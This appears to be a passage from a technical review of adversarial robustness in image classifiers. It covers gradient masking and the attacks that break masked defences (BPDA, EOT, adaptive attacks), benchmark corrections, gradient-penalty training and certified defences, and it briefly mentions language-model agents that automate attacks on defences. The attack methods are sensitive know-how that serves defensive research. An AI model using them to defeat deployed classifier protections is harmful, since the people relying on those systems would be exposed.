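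## Whether accuracy under attack can be trusted

Advocates of proofs have long argued that the next attack may always lower an accuracy that lacks a proof. DiffPure became another example when better attacks cut its measured accuracy from 70.64% to between 17% and 47%. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) describe an arms race in which nobody can guarantee that a new defence will withstand new attacks, and they doubt that attack-based evidence is good enough for safety-critical systems. They also concede that certification slows networks down and often makes them less accurate.

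Advocates of empirical defences reply that standard evaluations now give stable results, at least for adversarial training. Croce and colleagues found that the best recorded attack on Mądry and colleagues' network beat the second best by 0.03 percentage points, and the second beat the third by 0.04. Even *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which describes a persistent cycle of proposed and broken defences, says adversarial training remains empirically robust.

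Gradient masking explains many of the failures in that cycle.

### How gradient masking arises

A defence masks its gradients if following them no longer leads an attacker to adversarial examples, even though the examples still exist.

The simplest case is the saturation described in the first section, where very large logits make the computer round the gradient to zero. An attacker can avoid this by dividing the logits by a constant or using a loss that doesn't depend on their scale.

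Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three further causes and a way around each.

Shattered gradients come from operations that have no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. A tiny change to the colour value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence on the forward pass and substituted a smooth function on the backward pass, a method they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a preprocessing step g returns something close to its input, as JPEG compression does, the substitute can simply be the identity:

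∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Each step then points in a slightly wrong direction, but over many steps the attack still succeeds.

Randomised gradients come from defences that change the input or the network at random on every run. A gradient from one run describes a version of the network that the attacker will probably never meet again. The remedy is to average over many runs, which works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

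∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(t_i(x)),

where t is the random transformation and t₁ to t_n are samples of it. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and the attacks on diffusion purifiers in the previous section used it.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times in a loop, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds together. If the loop g cleans the image before the classifier f sees it, the attacker can restrict the search to images that g leaves unchanged. The attacker writes these images as h(z), so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and differentiates f(h(z)) with respect to z without differentiating the loop.

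### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack has failed because of the gradients:

- a single-step attack does better than an iterative one
- a black-box attack, which has no access to the gradients, does better than a white-box one
- an attack with an unlimited budget doesn't fool the network every time
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
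- a larger budget doesn't lead to more successful attacks

Authors don't always recognise these signs in their own results. In 2019, Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami proposed a defence that combines many small classifiers through an error-correcting code. They reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on colour values from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so with ten equally common classes no classifier can be more than 10% accurate. Verma and Swami took the decline in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues traced the problem to a numerically unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials in the implementation. They removed it and strengthened the attack, and accuracy at a budget of 8/255 fell from the reported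 57% to under 5%.

A defence can show none of the five signs and still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every kind of masking. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

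### From distillation to the nine defences of 2018

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and others proposed in 2015, was an early and influential defence. They trained a network with its logits divided by a large temperature T, then trained a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. Setting T back to 1 for use made the second network's scaled logits T times larger than in training, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. The success rate of the attacks they tried fell from about 95% to 0.5%. In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke the defence by dividing the logits by a large constant. The following year they evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

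Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The rows use different budgets, so their accuracies aren't comparable.

| Defence | Why the original attacks failed | Data | Claimed accuracy | After the new attack |
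|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered gradients | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | Shattered and randomised gradients | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomised gradients | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Random pruning of units | Randomised gradients | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbours | Confident examples not tried | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
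| PixelDefend | Vanishing gradients | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing gradients | MNIST | – | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | – | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | – | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The inventors of random resizing had considered a stronger attack that covered more of the possible transformations, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". EOT, which needed only a sample of those transformations, reduced accuracy to zero even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

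Thermometer encoding also weakened adversarial training. The combination was claimed to be 80% accurate under attack, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The network had trained against a weak attack, so it never learned to withstand a strong one. In the original paper, examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than the white-box attack did, which was a warning sign.

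Both defences that held up were forms of adversarial training. At a budget of about 4/255, cascade training kept only 15% accuracy, while PGD training kept over 70%.

### The thirteen defences of 2020

By 2020, nearly every new defence was published with an adaptive attack designed to test it, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this had made evaluations reliable. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They did so with existing techniques, which the original evaluations had used badly, often by reusing an attack designed for an earlier defence.

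The table counts how many of the thirteen defences illustrate each kind of correction. Most illustrate more than one.

| What the successful attack did | Defences |
|---|---|
| Attacked the whole defence, including any preprocessing | 7 |
| Concentrated on the one or two components that mattered | 6 |
| Pursued an easier objective, such as imitating a clean image of another class | 6 |
| Replaced a loss that could be high without the attack succeeding | 5 |
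| Used a different optimiser, more steps or more restarts | 5 |
| Beat adversarial training that had relied on a weak attack | 3 |

The most extreme defence was k-winners-take-all, which masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which values are kept, so the loss jumps and the gradient at a point is almost no guide to the loss nearby. The reported accuracy under attack was 50.0% for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, so the masking had also made the adversarial training ineffective.

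Another defence added noise to the input and flagged any image whose logits shifted too much. It caught PGD examples because they were unusually confident, and the smallest successful perturbations because they lay unusually close to the decision boundary. The original evaluation used EOT to average over the noise, but with the usual objective, which still produced overconfident examples. Tramèr and colleagues kept the averaging but matched the logits of a clean image from another class. The detection rate fell from a claimed 71.4% to zero.

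A third defence compressed images of digits before classifying them. Its inventors tested it only on adversarial examples made for the undefended network, and claimed over 75% accuracy against attackers who could change 55 pixels. This claim was implausible, because people start to read a digit differently after changes to about 25 pixels. An attack that accounted for the compression fooled the defended network by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as it takes to fool an undefended network.

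Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. Language-model agents may make automation possible. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which one agent broke 13% of real defence implementations and another broke 21%. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so they could probably break more now. If they can soon write good adaptive attacks, weak defences should fail earlier, perhaps before publication.

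### RobustBench's rules and corrections

Because of this history, RobustBench accepts only defences whose gradients are generally non-zero, and it excludes those that use randomness or run an optimisation at test time. Croce and colleagues argue that the excluded defences usually make attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard attack works reliably against all of them.

The maintainers run AutoAttack on each network themselves and invite others to try adaptive attacks. A separate column of the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack also issues a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished.

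Several corrected entries support the advocates of proofs. The last column gives the score of the adversarially trained network that the defence modifies.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse on the record-holding network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
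| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |
| Manifold regularisation | 1.35% | 1.35% | – |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | 0.26% | 0.26% | – |

The neural-ODE defence adds a block whose internal state is meant to settle at the same stable point despite small disturbances. It seemed to raise the original network's accuracy under attack by almost five points. But adversarial examples made for the original network reduced the modified network's accuracy to 64.20%, over two points below the original's. MeanSparse also looked like an improvement under AutoAttack, but was slightly worse than the original network under BPDA. In both cases, the added component had weakened the attack more than it had strengthened the network.

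AutoAttack cut the accuracy of k-winners-take-all from the reported 52.4% to 18.50%. Running Square Attack thirty times instead of once reduced it further to 7.40%. This case led Croce and colleagues to add the automatic warning.

The last two defences in the table are regularisers. Manifold regularisation penalises differences in the output between neighbouring points, and the Jacobian method trains the network's input gradients to look like natural images. AutoAttack alone reduced the accuracy of both to nearly zero. Not all regularisers fail this way, since curvature regularisation keeps 38.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and local linearity regularisation keeps 52.84%.

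Accuracy measured under attack has held up well for plain adversarial training. For eleven adversarially trained networks, the leaderboard lists a lower accuracy from an evaluation that added another strong attack to AutoAttack, but the difference is at most 0.13 percentage points. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has lost less than two points, although it was for years a standard target for new attacks.

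That evidence is weaker for less-studied networks. If an entry's two accuracies are identical, this may only mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack. Adversarial training can also mask gradients. Talluri cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, can do so with some batch sizes, learning rates and penalty weights. Talluri also cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. How much that matters depends on the size of the improvement, and known improvements have been tiny for the adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard.

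A certificate also relies on software. Talluri mentions a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verifiers. These bugs could lead the verifiers to certify an image that has an adversarial example.

AutoAttack scores have been reliable to within a fraction of a percentage point for deterministic, adversarially trained networks, but wrong by two to eleven points for some networks with unusual components, so their reliability for the first group can't be assumed for the second.

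### The canary audit

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, proposed testing defended networks on deliberately chosen weak points, or canaries:

1. Train a reference network and give each training image the score m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁, where m is the margin of the correct class over the runner-up. This estimates the lowest margin an attacker could reach within the budget.
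2. Take the 1% of images with the lowest scores, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10, and relabel each as its runner-up class.
3. Train a new network on the altered dataset with the defence under test.
4. Find the planted images that the network classifies with the false label, and use 20 steps of PGD to push each one towards its original label.

With Mądry-style training, the network learned the false label for 67.40% of the planted images. PGD with a budget of 8/255 restored the correct label on 91.10% of these. It succeeded on only 36.82% of the ordinary test images that the network classified correctly.

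These percentages measure opposite events, because an attack on an ordinary image turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, while the attack on a planted image corrects a mistake that the auditors put there. Jung and Szyller chose images near a decision boundary, and the network had been trained on thousands of correctly labelled images of the same classes, so it isn't surprising that a small perturbation restored the right answer.

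Their control experiment supports this reading. They matched each planted image with an ordinary training image of the same class and a similar score, and left its label unchanged. The network still classified 23.80% of these controls as the runner-up class. PGD corrected 99.16% of these mistakes, using smaller perturbations than the planted images required (2.82/255 on average, against 3.87/255). Planting false labels therefore made the mistakes more common but didn't make them easier to reverse. In another experiment, training on ten copies of each planted image instead of one made the network learn more of the false labels, and recovery fell from 65.60% to 35.88%.

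The audit therefore doesn't show that published robust accuracies are too high. It uses a standard attack that is weaker than AutoAttack, and the network's accuracy under PGD was slightly higher with the canaries (51.31%) than without them (49.43%).

PGD restored 61.13% of the learned canaries at half the usual budget, so some predictions are far more fragile than the average accuracy at 8/255 suggests. Recovery rates also differed between defences with similar robust accuracy. The MART network had a robust accuracy of 52.72% and a recovery rate of 88.59%, while the TRADES network had 49.79% and 64.29%. Both accuracies were close to the Mądry-style network's. This comparison is only rough because each defence had its own set of canaries.

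No attack restored a label within an image's certified radius under either of the certified defences, randomised smoothing and CROWN-IBP. With smoothing, the average radius was 0.061 for the planted images and 0.449 for ordinary ones, so the smaller radii correctly indicated which predictions were fragile. Accuracy under attack does not show how fragile the prediction for a new image is.

### Reading a new claim

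*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports a result from 2026 that would beat the leaderboard record if it held up. Its network is made of small oscillators, which are unit vectors that start in random positions and rotate under the influence of the image and neighbouring oscillators. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns to classify, and never trains on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the paper reports 76.63% accuracy under attack and 86.81% on clean images, with 358 times less training computation than the record-holding network.

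That number comes from a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which averages each gradient over 20 runs but includes only two gradient attacks and leaves out Square Attack and FAB. DiffPure scores 71.29% in the same comparison, but attacks that used its full gradient cut its accuracy to 46% or less. A high score on this test is therefore not enough to show that a defence is robust, although the oscillator network unrolls far fewer steps than DiffPure and should be easier to differentiate.

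The paper includes several checks for gradient masking, and the network passes some of them. Accuracy under PGD falls steadily from 79.80% with 10 steps to 76.10% with 100. Square Attack, which the researchers ran separately, leaves accuracy at 81.81%, so it is weaker than the gradient attacks, as it should be if the gradients aren't masked.

In the transfer test, adversarial examples made for an ordinary ResNet-50 reduce the oscillator network's accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the 76.63% it keeps under an attack with full access to it. The attack made without any knowledge of the network did more damage, which is the second warning sign on the list. The sign is especially strong here because Tramèr and colleagues found that transfer attacks are usually weak, and succeed less than half the time even at their best. The researchers acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the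 accuracy further, but they still present 76.63% as their main result.

The figure to compare with other defences is therefore at most 70.59%, three points below the leaderboard record. It would probably fall further if an image counted as a failure whenever any attack succeeded on it.

The robustness is also oddly sensitive to the settings. Changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raises clean accuracy to 92.06% but reduces accuracy under attack to 0.03%. Two runs with identical listed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%. The two-dimensional network may have a special stability that the four-dimensional one lacks, as the researchers suggest, or its gradients may be harder for an attack to follow.

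Two small experiments would help to settle this. The first is to make adversarial examples for the four-dimensional network, whose gradients are evidently usable for attacks, and try them on the two-dimensional one. The second is to test the version trained without randomness, which scored 76.81% in the researchers' test, against all four attacks in the standard AutoAttack and then against an adaptive attack from someone outside the team.

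## Whether a penalty can replace an attack in training

In a linear model, training with a penalty can be exactly equivalent to training against an attack. Researchers disagree about how far this equivalence extends to networks whose loss is curved. Advocates of gradient penalties argue that much of adversarial training's search for perturbations is unnecessary, because the network's slope at the clean image already shows which small perturbation does the most damage. Advocates of adversarial training reply that the slope at one point poorly predicts the loss 8/255 away.

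### Linear models

Logistic regression with labels y = ±1 gives each image a margin m = y(w·x + b) and a loss of log(1 + e^(−m)). An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁. The loss always rises as the margin falls, so the perturbation that minimises the margin also maximises the loss:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of log(1 + exp(−y(w·(x + δ) + b))) = log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))).

Training on the worst perturbation is therefore the same as subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from every margin. It needs no search and involves no approximation.

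An ordinary ℓ1 penalty sits outside the loss instead: log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this makes a large difference. The outside penalty pushes every non-zero weight towards zero with a constant force λ. The inside penalty pushes with force ε·p, where

p = 1 / (1 + exp(m − ε‖w‖₁))

is the probability that the model gives the wrong class under attack. If the worst-case margin is 3, p is 0.047, so the push is about a twentieth of its maximum. The inside penalty fades once an image is safe, while the outside one never does. With λ = ε, the outside penalty gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the logistic loss never rises faster than the margin falls.

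In deep networks, a weight penalty added to the training loss can greatly overestimate the damage an attack can do. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST from adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.25. With an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer instead, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit.

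The outside penalty is also exactly equivalent to an attack, but by a different attacker. Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor proved this in 2009 for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss h(x) = max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). Their attacker has a single budget c to divide among all the training examples, so that ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δ_n‖ ≤ c. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, then

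min over w, b of max over δ of Σ h(x_i + δ_i) = min over w, b of ( Σ h(x_i) + c‖w‖_* ),

where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. To see why, note that moving an example by a distance r raises its hinge loss by at most r‖w‖_*, so the attacker can add at most c‖w‖_* in total. Spending the whole budget on one misclassified example achieves this, and inseparable data always contain one.

An ordinary weight penalty is the exact defence against an attacker whose budget is shared across all the images. It is only a rough defence against the attacker in robustness benchmarks, who can change every image by up to ε.

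### DataGrad

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, extended the connection to deep networks. Their objective, DataGrad, adds a penalty λR(g) to the loss, where g is the input gradient and R measures its size. They avoid double backpropagation as follows:

1. Compute g with an ordinary backward pass.
2. Compute the gradient of R at g and call it d. If R is the ℓ1 norm, d = sign(g).
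3. Form a new image x̂ = x + φd, where φ is small.
4. Estimate the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights as (∇_θL(x̂) − ∇_θL(x))/φ.

Adding this estimate to the gradient of the clean loss gives

(1 − λ/φ)·∇_θL(x) + (λ/φ)·∇_θL(x̂).

This is the update for training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. Setting λ = φ/2 gives the equal mixture that Goodfellow and colleagues used, and λ = φ leaves out the clean images. Ororbia and colleagues concluded that several early forms of adversarial training had been optimising the DataGrad objective.

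This conclusion holds only when φ is small, because step 4 approximates a derivative by a finite difference. Adversarial training sets φ to the whole budget. The update then lowers the loss at a point 8/255 from the clean image, whereas a true gradient penalty lowers the slope at the clean image itself. The two are equivalent only when the loss is linear.

### The second-order term

To see how much curvature matters, write the perturbation as δ = εs, where each entry of s lies between −1 and 1. To second order, the loss is

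L(x + εs) ≈ L(x) + ε(g·s) + ½ε²(sᵀHs),

where H is the Hessian. Going from 2/255 to 8/255 in the same direction multiplies the gradient term by 4 and the curvature term by 16.

Suppose the clean loss is 0.1 and, at 2/255, the gradient term adds 0.1 and the curvature term 0.05. The total of 0.25 is below log 2, or 0.69, so the prediction is still correct. At 8/255 the two terms grow to 0.4 and 0.8, and the total is 1.3, which means the network gives the correct class a probability of 27%. Leaving out the curvature term would give an estimate of 0.5, which looks safe because it is below log 2.

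Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. The gap between the network trained with their stronger gradient penalty and the best PGD-trained network grew from 1.7 points at 2/255 to 12.7 points at 8/255. CURE and LLR penalise curvature for this reason.

The second-order argument doesn't prove that a gradient penalty fails at 8/255, because training with the penalty might also reduce the curvature, even though the penalty has no curvature term. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

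### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training also relies on the loss being nearly linear throughout the perturbation budget. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter observed in 2020 that training on FGSM examples can work for a while and then suddenly fail, a failure they called catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a failure in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment,

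E[ cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ],

where η is random noise within the budget. An alignment of 1 means that the gradient points the same way at both places. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass, so the gradient at the clean image had become almost useless as a guide to the loss nearby.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, examined the shape of the loss after such a collapse. Their network had trained on FGSM steps of 8/255. Its accuracy was still high after a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply after a step of 2/255 in the same direction. The network correctly classified the clean image and the image with the usual training perturbation, but misclassified a region between them. Training did not discourage this because it never evaluated the loss in that region.

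The failure doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, starting FGSM from a random point helped only up to a budget of 9/255. They found that the random start works by making perturbations shorter on average, whereas Wong and colleagues had suggested that it works by making them more varied. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did about as well as the random version (45.35% against 45.60% accuracy under PGD, both with early stopping). PGD training also did no worse when they forced every perturbation into a corner of the allowed set, where each colour value moves by the full 8/255.

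Teymourian and colleagues again blame too little variety, but their results suggest that step size matters more. Their method, SORA, compares the slope along the attack direction before and after each step and shortens later steps if the loss is curving. On a set of medical images, removing this rule cut accuracy under PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation in step size cut it only to 45.35%.

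Researchers are still proposing other explanations. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the failure to drifting weights.

### Aligning the gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds the penalty

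λ · ( 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) )

to FGSM training. It supports the attack and can't replace it, because a perfectly linear network has an alignment of 1 however steep it is. They also tried two older penalties in the same role. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five training runs. Each network was trained and tested at the same budget.

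| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a gradient-norm penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM with CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, any of the three penalties can replace nine of the ten attack steps with a loss of about three points. At 16/255, the penalty that limits the size of the gradient is no longer reliable, and its results varied widely between runs. The two penalties that compare gradients at different points did much better, which is consistent with the second-order argument.

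GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because it needs double backpropagation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that aligning logits instead of gradients takes half the time and gives better results. Pan and Yao (*FastAT Benchmark*, 2026) retrained more than twenty fast methods on CIFAR-10 with one network and one recipe. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack in 7,027 seconds. NuAT, a single-step method that also penalises changes in the network's output, reached 50.10% in 2,937 seconds, and GradAlign reached 47.99% in 5,612 seconds.

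Such methods can be fragile, however. ELLE, which penalises departures from linearity, averaged 32.46% on the same benchmark, but the standard deviation over three runs was 25 points, so at least one run probably collapsed. On the medical images, Teymourian and colleagues found that N-FGSM, which does well on CIFAR-10, had only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while SORA had 35.54%.

### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

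The best evidence for training with no attack at all comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They judged that no earlier gradient penalty, including Finlay and Oberman's, had been competitive with adversarial training on ImageNet. Their own loss is the first-order penalty with adjusted weights:

0.8·L(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇L(x)‖₁,

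where σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of colour values before they enter the network. They trained a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, with this loss and compared it with three-step adversarial training from the same kind of pretrained starting point. Training saw only clean images and took 63% as long per batch. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
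|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Three-step PGD at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Strengthening the penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Gradient masking seems unlikely, since examples transferred from the adversarially trained network reduced accuracy less than a direct attack did, and doubling the number of AutoAttack iterations changed almost nothing. Training with the penalty was also more stable than FGSM training with a random start, which collapsed on the same transformer.

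Gradient penalties came close to matching adversarial training when networks used smooth activation functions. Optimising the penalty requires second derivatives, which miss the kinks in a ReLU network, so the optimiser gets no information about units switching on or off. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect of the activation on a ResNet-50. With ReLUs, the penalty gave 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack and reduced clean accuracy to 16.94%. With the smooth activation SiLU, it gave 30.58% under AutoAttack, compared with 33.40% for adversarial training. The same change of activation improved adversarial training by less than two points. Older comparisons that used ReLUs may therefore have understated how well gradient penalties can work.

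The remaining gap grows quickly with the budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. It might be wider at the smaller budgets if the adversarially trained network had been trained at those budgets. The two transformers had almost the same average gradient norm and curvature at clean images, but the penalised network's curvature and loss rose faster along the path of an attack. Adding a curvature penalty at the clean image would probably not close the gap, because the networks differ mainly away from the clean images, where such a penalty does not measure curvature.

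The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its class gradients with the edges in each image, with no penalty on gradient size, and it reached 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255.

Their test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is less informative because the baseline was weak. The penalty scored 39.60% under AutoAttack and three-step adversarial training scored 42.05%, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already reached 44.54% on the same architecture using FGSM with GradAlign, in a tenth as many passes through the data. The penalty is therefore at least 4.9 points behind what training with a single attack step can achieve at this perturbation size.

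### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, went further and removed the input gradient too. Their method relies on the fact that, for any particular vector z of inputs to a layer, the ReLU acts as a simple matrix:

ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z,

where v is the vector z − |z| scaled to length one. The layer's non-linear effect is the correction ReLU(z) − z. For each layer, the method sends this correction through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out, which gives a shift φ_l in the logits. The training loss then penalises the network if adding a random multiple of φ_l, between −1 and 1, would change its prediction. All of this takes only forward passes, followed by the usual backward pass for the weights.

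The corrections seem to pick out vulnerable directions. Mapped back to the input, they span seven dimensions out of 784 on MNIST. Removing those seven from AutoAttack's perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing seven random dimensions cut it only to 25.42%.

Johnson and Rim measured the ℓ2 budget as a fraction of each image's length. Training took about as long as with three steps of PGD, and they report that it matched 40-step adversarial training up to a budget of 0.012. That result means little, because at 0.012 the undefended network scored 99.10%, only ten test images fewer than the penalised network's 99.20%. Larger budgets are a better test:

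| Budget | Undefended | Penalty | Three-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| ℓ2, 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| ℓ∞, 0.100 | 25.00% | 70.05% | 86.47% | 88.67% |

The penalty provides real robustness, but less than training on attacks does, and the gap widens as the perturbation budget grows. Johnson and Rim expected this, since their formula describes the network only near the clean image. The hardest dataset they tested was MNIST.

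### What would settle the question at 8/255

The CIFAR-10 comparisons so far don't settle whether a penalty can replace an attack, because the penalised networks used ReLUs, were compared with weak baselines or were trained without synthetic images. A decisive experiment would train two copies of one network with smooth activations, using the same synthetic images and the same total computation. One copy would use ten-step adversarial training, and the other would use a penalty that involves no search for adversarial examples. Both would need equally thorough tuning and several training runs. Their robustness should be compared at equal clean accuracy, using AutoAttack and then an adaptive attack.

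The small vision transformer of Wu and colleagues would be a good choice, since it scored 71.31% under AutoAttack after adversarial training. If a penalty brought the same transformer to about 70%, searching for adversarial examples during training would be unnecessary at 8/255. If the penalty stayed five or more points behind after equal tuning, the most likely reason would be that training has to examine the loss away from the clean image. The second outcome is more likely, because the gap on ImageNet was already 4.5 points at half the budget.

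## What a proof of robustness costs

Training on attacks or with penalties makes a network harder to attack but doesn't prove that it is robust. Networks that come with a proof are much less accurate. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the top network on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best certified accuracy is 35.84% for a network with standard ReLUs and 40.39% for SortNet.

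Attacks give an upper bound on true robust accuracy and proofs give a lower bound, so the gap has several possible explanations. The certified networks may be easier to attack, or they may be more robust than anyone has proved. The record network may also have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

### Certified and attacked accuracy at the same budget

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is smaller in the ℓ2 norm. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Zekai Wang and others, 2023) reports 84.86% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports 70.7% certified accuracy at the same budget. Its classifier is a diffusion model. For each class, it denoises the image at many noise levels and adds up the weighted errors, then picks the class with the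 smallest total. Randomised smoothing provides the certificate. The 70.7% comes from 512 test images, so its standard error is about two percentage points.

| Benchmark | Defence | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Adversarial training | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
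| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Adversarial training | 95.54% | 84.86% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Smoothed diffusion classifier | 91.2% | – | 70.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | Diffusion smoothing | 79% | – | 64% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues' smoothed classifier certifies almost three times as many images as LipNeXt, partly because it starts from a pretrained transformer. The lead is far too large to be due to chance, even with a standard error of five points.

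Smoothing does much worse without such a classifier. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with no extra training data, four earlier smoothing methods certified between 11.3% and 18.6% of images at a radius of 1, and the diffusion classifier certified 32.8%. Comparing these results with those for pretrained classifiers exaggerates the benefit of pretraining, because a radius of 1 is a harsher test on a small image. Enlarging a picture from 64 to 224 pixels a side by copying pixels multiplies the length of a perturbation by 3.5.

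### How much of the gap is real vulnerability
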